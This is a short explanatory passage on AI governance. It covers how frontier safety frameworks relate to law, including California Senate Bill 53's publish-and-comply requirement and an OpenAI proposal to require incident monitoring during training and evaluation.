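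What developers promise in their safety frameworks matters more now that laws refer to those documents. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that new legislation increasingly treats the frameworks as a way to hold developers accountable. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, so a developer that writes a looser framework also loosens some of its legal obligations, within the limits the law sets. In *Pacing our model development*, OpenAI called for California to change the law to require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, so that this duty would no longer depend on what each developer chose to promise.
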